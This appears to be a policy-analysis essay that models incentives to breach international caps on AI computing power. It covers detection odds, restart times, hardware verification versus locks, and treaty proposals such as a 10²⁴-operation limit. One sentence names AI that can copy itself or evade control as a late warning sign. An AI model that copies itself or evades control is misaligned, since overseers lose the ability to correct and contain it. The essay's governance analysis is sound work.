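Larger projects are easier to find, though. In *Part III* of a report series on hardware controls for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that inspectors take apart and test a random one in every thousand new chips. If the test always recognises a doctored chip, a state that tried to get 1,000 of them past inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of being caught, rising to over 99 percent with 5,000. If a project with four times as many chips is twice as fast but is found four times as soon, it makes only half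 as much progress in secret. A state may therefore make the most progress in secret with a small, slow project.

How quickly rivals can restart depends on what they gave up. A company that kept its chips and staff might need weeks, while one that has to build a data centre needs much longer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site at 12. Finke recommends that a country leaving such an agreement give four months' notice. Rivals able to restart in one month would lose nothing to a country that honestly observed the notice period, but rivals that had to build a gigawatt-scale site would still need another eight months after it ended. A longer notice period would protect them better, but it would also hold back a party that wanted to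 leave because a country outside the agreement was catching up. Notice doesn't help much against secret preparation, which gave the Soviet Union most of its head start in 1961.

### How good the odds have to be

A head start is worth having only if it improves the breacher's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie's model of a cap between two equal powers uses three quantities:

- U(W), the value of winning the race safely, where keeping the agreement is worth 1,
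- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both,
- P(W|D), the chance that the party that breaches first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. The cap is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5, the value of winning, and P(doom) = 0.1 as reasonable. The cap then holds as long as the breacher's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. If winning is worth 2, that chance must be below 0.56.

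If the danger is high enough, breaching the cap isn't worthwhile even for a party that is certain to win. Setting P(W|D) to 1 shows that this happens when P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The report gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which is correct only when U(W) is 2.

| U(W) | Highest stable chance of winning, if P(doom) = 0.1 | Stable whatever the odds if P(doom) exceeds | Threshold as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
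| 1.5 | 0.74 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 90% | 10% |

The error makes a cap look much safer than it is when the prize is large. With U(W) at 4 and a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, anyone with more than about a 36 percent chance of winning would expect to gain from a breach, but the printed threshold implies that nobody would breach. The 0.74 figure doesn't depend on the misprint.

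The result is very sensitive to U(W), which depends on what states want. If a state values territory and resources in proportion to their size and has half of the world's, winning would double what it has, so U(W) is 2. If it has a tenth, U(W) is 10. For a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, U(W) is close to 1. Aarne and Petrie's 1.5 is a compromise between these views, and they offer no evidence about how actual governments think.

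Inspections can deter a breach only to a limited extent. Even if rivals notice immediately, a breacher that was level with them still has about an even chance of winning the race that follows. At P(doom) = 0.1, that is enough to make a breach worthwhile once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. A state that valued resources in proportion to their quantity and held less than 45 percent of the world's total would prefer an open race to the cap, so it presumably wouldn't have signed.

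For a state with U(W) at 1.5, the speed of detection could determine whether it breaks the cap. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of head start multiplies the odds of winning by 1.5. The three-month head start in the earlier example then gives the breacher a 77 percent chance of winning, which is enough for it to break the cap. If inspectors find the project after five months rather than ten, the head start falls to two months and the chance to 69 percent, so the state complies. Cutting the restart time from a month to two weeks instead would lower the chance to about 73 percent, just under the threshold.

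### What the model leaves out

Treating defeat as no better than extinction makes the cap look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Let L be the value of losing to a rival. The condition becomes

(1 − P(doom)) × (P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × L) < 1.

If a defeated state keeps half of what the agreement gave it, the highest chance of winning at which the cap is stable falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If it keeps three quarters, that threshold falls to 0.48, and the state would breach even if its rivals noticed at once. Splitting the prize more evenly can therefore weaken a cap in this model, because a state loses less if its breach fails. In the models of winner-take-all races, a larger share for the loser usually discouraged racing because it made winning matter less. The two results are consistent if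 the loser's gain comes out of the winner's prize. Otherwise, a milder defeat makes racing more attractive.

The model also holds the danger fixed, whereas a party with a long lead could use some of that time to work on safety. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.4, a breach isn't worthwhile even if the party is certain to win. But if a long lead let the party halve the danger to 0.2, a breach would be worthwhile at any chance of winning above 83 percent. Slow detection can therefore make a breach more attractive in two ways, by improving the party's odds of winning and by making the race seem safer.

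A party that is already ahead has less reason to join the agreement. Using Aarne and Petrie's numbers, if it has an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, the race is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement is worth only 1. They suggest that the trailing party could make up the difference with concessions.

### Watching the chips or locking them

Aarne and Petrie compare two uses for a tamper-resistant processor built into each AI chip. The processor could let inspectors verify what the chip has done, or it could block forbidden work.

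An agreement that relies only on verification does not physically prevent a breach, but the other parties learn of it quickly and can respond with their own chips, which keeps the breacher's chance of winning close to one half. However, because the agreement leaves every party with large amounts of unrestricted computing power, all of them can switch it to forbidden work as soon as one breaches. The agreement could then collapse into a faster and more dangerous race than the one it replaced. If the parties foresee this, their fear of the race may help to keep the agreement in place.

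Hardware that blocks violations makes most breaches impossible. But a state that found a reliable way to bypass the block could run forbidden work while its rivals' chips were still locked. If the method required physical tampering, the state would have to unlock chips one at a time, which would keep the breach slow. A flaw in the chips' software could let it unlock a great many at once.

Two examples with invented numbers show the difference under the head-start formula. If a cheat under a verification agreement runs at a fifth of full speed for three months and its rivals restart in two weeks, the cheat's head start is 1.1 months. If a cheat that has broken the hardware lock runs at 80 percent of full speed for six months and its rivals need three months to unlock their own chips, the head start is 7.8 months. The restart time could be a real problem. Under one design that Aarne and Petrie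 discuss, every major power has to approve changes to the rules that the chips enforce, so the cheat, as one of those powers, could refuse to let the others unlock.

Which design is better depends on how likely somebody is to find such a flaw. A lock also gives a party that distrusts its rivals a new worry, because the party can't tell whether they have found a flaw.

### Why the time to respond can shrink

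Detecting a breach is useful only if there is still time to act on it. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind when both countries pause. If it then cheats while the leader keeps waiting, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is twice the original gap because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

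| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Inspection rate needed, in findings per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from the payoffs. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5, a successful breach 3.2 and an open race 1. If inspectors catch the breach in time, the race resumes. A breach is no better than cooperating once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If the time available to catch a breach halves, inspectors have to work about twice as hard to have the same chance of catching it.

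A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. People who fear a single successful breach would want far more inspection.

Inspection also costs money, and after month 18.9 in the example, it costs more than cooperation is worth to the countries. That point comes at month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. Halving the cost of inspection delays it to month 31.8. Committing both countries to the same safety research also delays it, perhaps to month 25.5, by making cooperation more valuable. Freezing the number of chips would keep the time to respond from shrinking.

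Evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection. If the two are also level in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, and whether an agreement can hold depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example, no affordable amount of inspection supports an agreement if a six-month lead is enough, but an agreement can last about a year if the lead must be 12 months.

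All these dates depend on chosen numbers and on the assumption that merely overtaking the other country is valuable. If the follower in Gan's example cheats for an entire 36-month pause, it overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after restarting. The follower would then gain from the breach only if it could use its lead while it lasted.

### How far the cap is below dangerous systems

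A three-month head start matters more under a high cap than a low one, because dangerous AI is closer. Suppose dangerous AI lies 12 months of full-speed progress above the cap. The secret project in the first example has made two months of that progress when its rivals discover it, so they have ten months to catch up, negotiate or sabotage it. If dangerous AI lies only one month above the cap, the project reaches it after five months, before anyone else discovers the project. If progress accelerates as AI improves, a three-month head start also gives a larger lead in capability under a higher cap.

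Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the two countries to agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and to slow down when those signs appear. Waiting until a model can copy itself or evade control may be too late.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, late 2025) proposes a treaty with a very low cap. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training it again. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly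 five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

By contrast, a country that seized its own monitored data centres could pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours with 100,000 chips running at the same rate. Getting from there to superintelligence would take far longer. Nobody knows how long, but Scher and colleagues concede that a country might manage it quickly while the chips exist. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, they think a breakout might take a decade or more.

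Scrapping the chips would raise the value of hiding some. Suppose a party kept a secret stock that let it work at a fifth of full speed, and its rivals found out after ten months but needed another five years to build new chips. The breacher couldn't go to full speed either, but over those 70 months it would make as much progress as 14 months at full speed, and nobody could match it.

The capability allowed under a fixed cap on computing power also rises over time. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so after some 15 months a legal run at the treaty's limit could produce a model as good as R1. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The Transformer alone brought the same gain as multiplying computing power by about 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. This is why Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research as well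 as large training runs. Without such a ban, inspectors would have to track smaller clusters each year, a third the size of the previous year's, and eventually home computers.

Timing matters as much as the height of the cap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, a breakout may take very little time, even with limited computing power. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, but the deletion would be hard to verify because a copy of a model is a file. OpenAI's automated research intern suggests that the leading companies are already approaching this point. A treaty that limits only new training would leave such systems available to a breacher.

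The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal with a much higher cap, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race and later pause AI development at about the level of top human experts. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040. With so little room above the cap, the plan relies on other protections. All AI research is public, so a cheat gains little from secret methods it developed before the breach, and each side can destroy the other's computing power. But publishing everything lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and in Gan's model evenly matched rivals have the least time to respond. The pause also lasts five years, far longer than any agreement in Gan's examples lasts without cheaper inspection or other changes.

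With a low cap, the parties give up more of what AI could do for them. If that made the agreement worth a fifth less, winning would be worth 1.875 times as much as keeping the agreement, instead of 1.5 times. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the highest chance of winning at which the agreement stays stable would then fall from 0.74 to 0.59. Lowering the cap helps only if the extra time to respond reduces the breacher's chance of winning by more than this drop.

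### Rules that hold little back

The head-start formula assumes that compliant parties make no progress. Under most of the 2026 proposals they would keep progressing, so a breacher's lead would grow only as fast as the difference between its rate of progress and theirs.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is an extreme case. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so the company keeps advancing at about 94 percent of its normal speed during the delay. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close, which may be true commercially.

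If every company stopped pretraining on those terms and one secretly carried on for ten months, it would gain about 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 months, or 18 days. A ban that long would probably slow progress more than this estimate suggests, since researchers would run out of improvements to make to ageing models. Even so, the prize for breaking it would be small, mainly because the ban would do so little to slow progress.

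Waiting periods slow progress more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait before using each new AI model for research would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new AI model. It is still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

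A company that ignored a 60-day waiting period while its competitors observed it could gain about four months on them, and the breach would be hard to detect. A secret data centre needs chips, power and builders, but a company that breaks a waiting period only has to let its own researchers use a model it already has. Satellites and chip registers would not reveal this, though an outside evaluator working inside the company might notice it.
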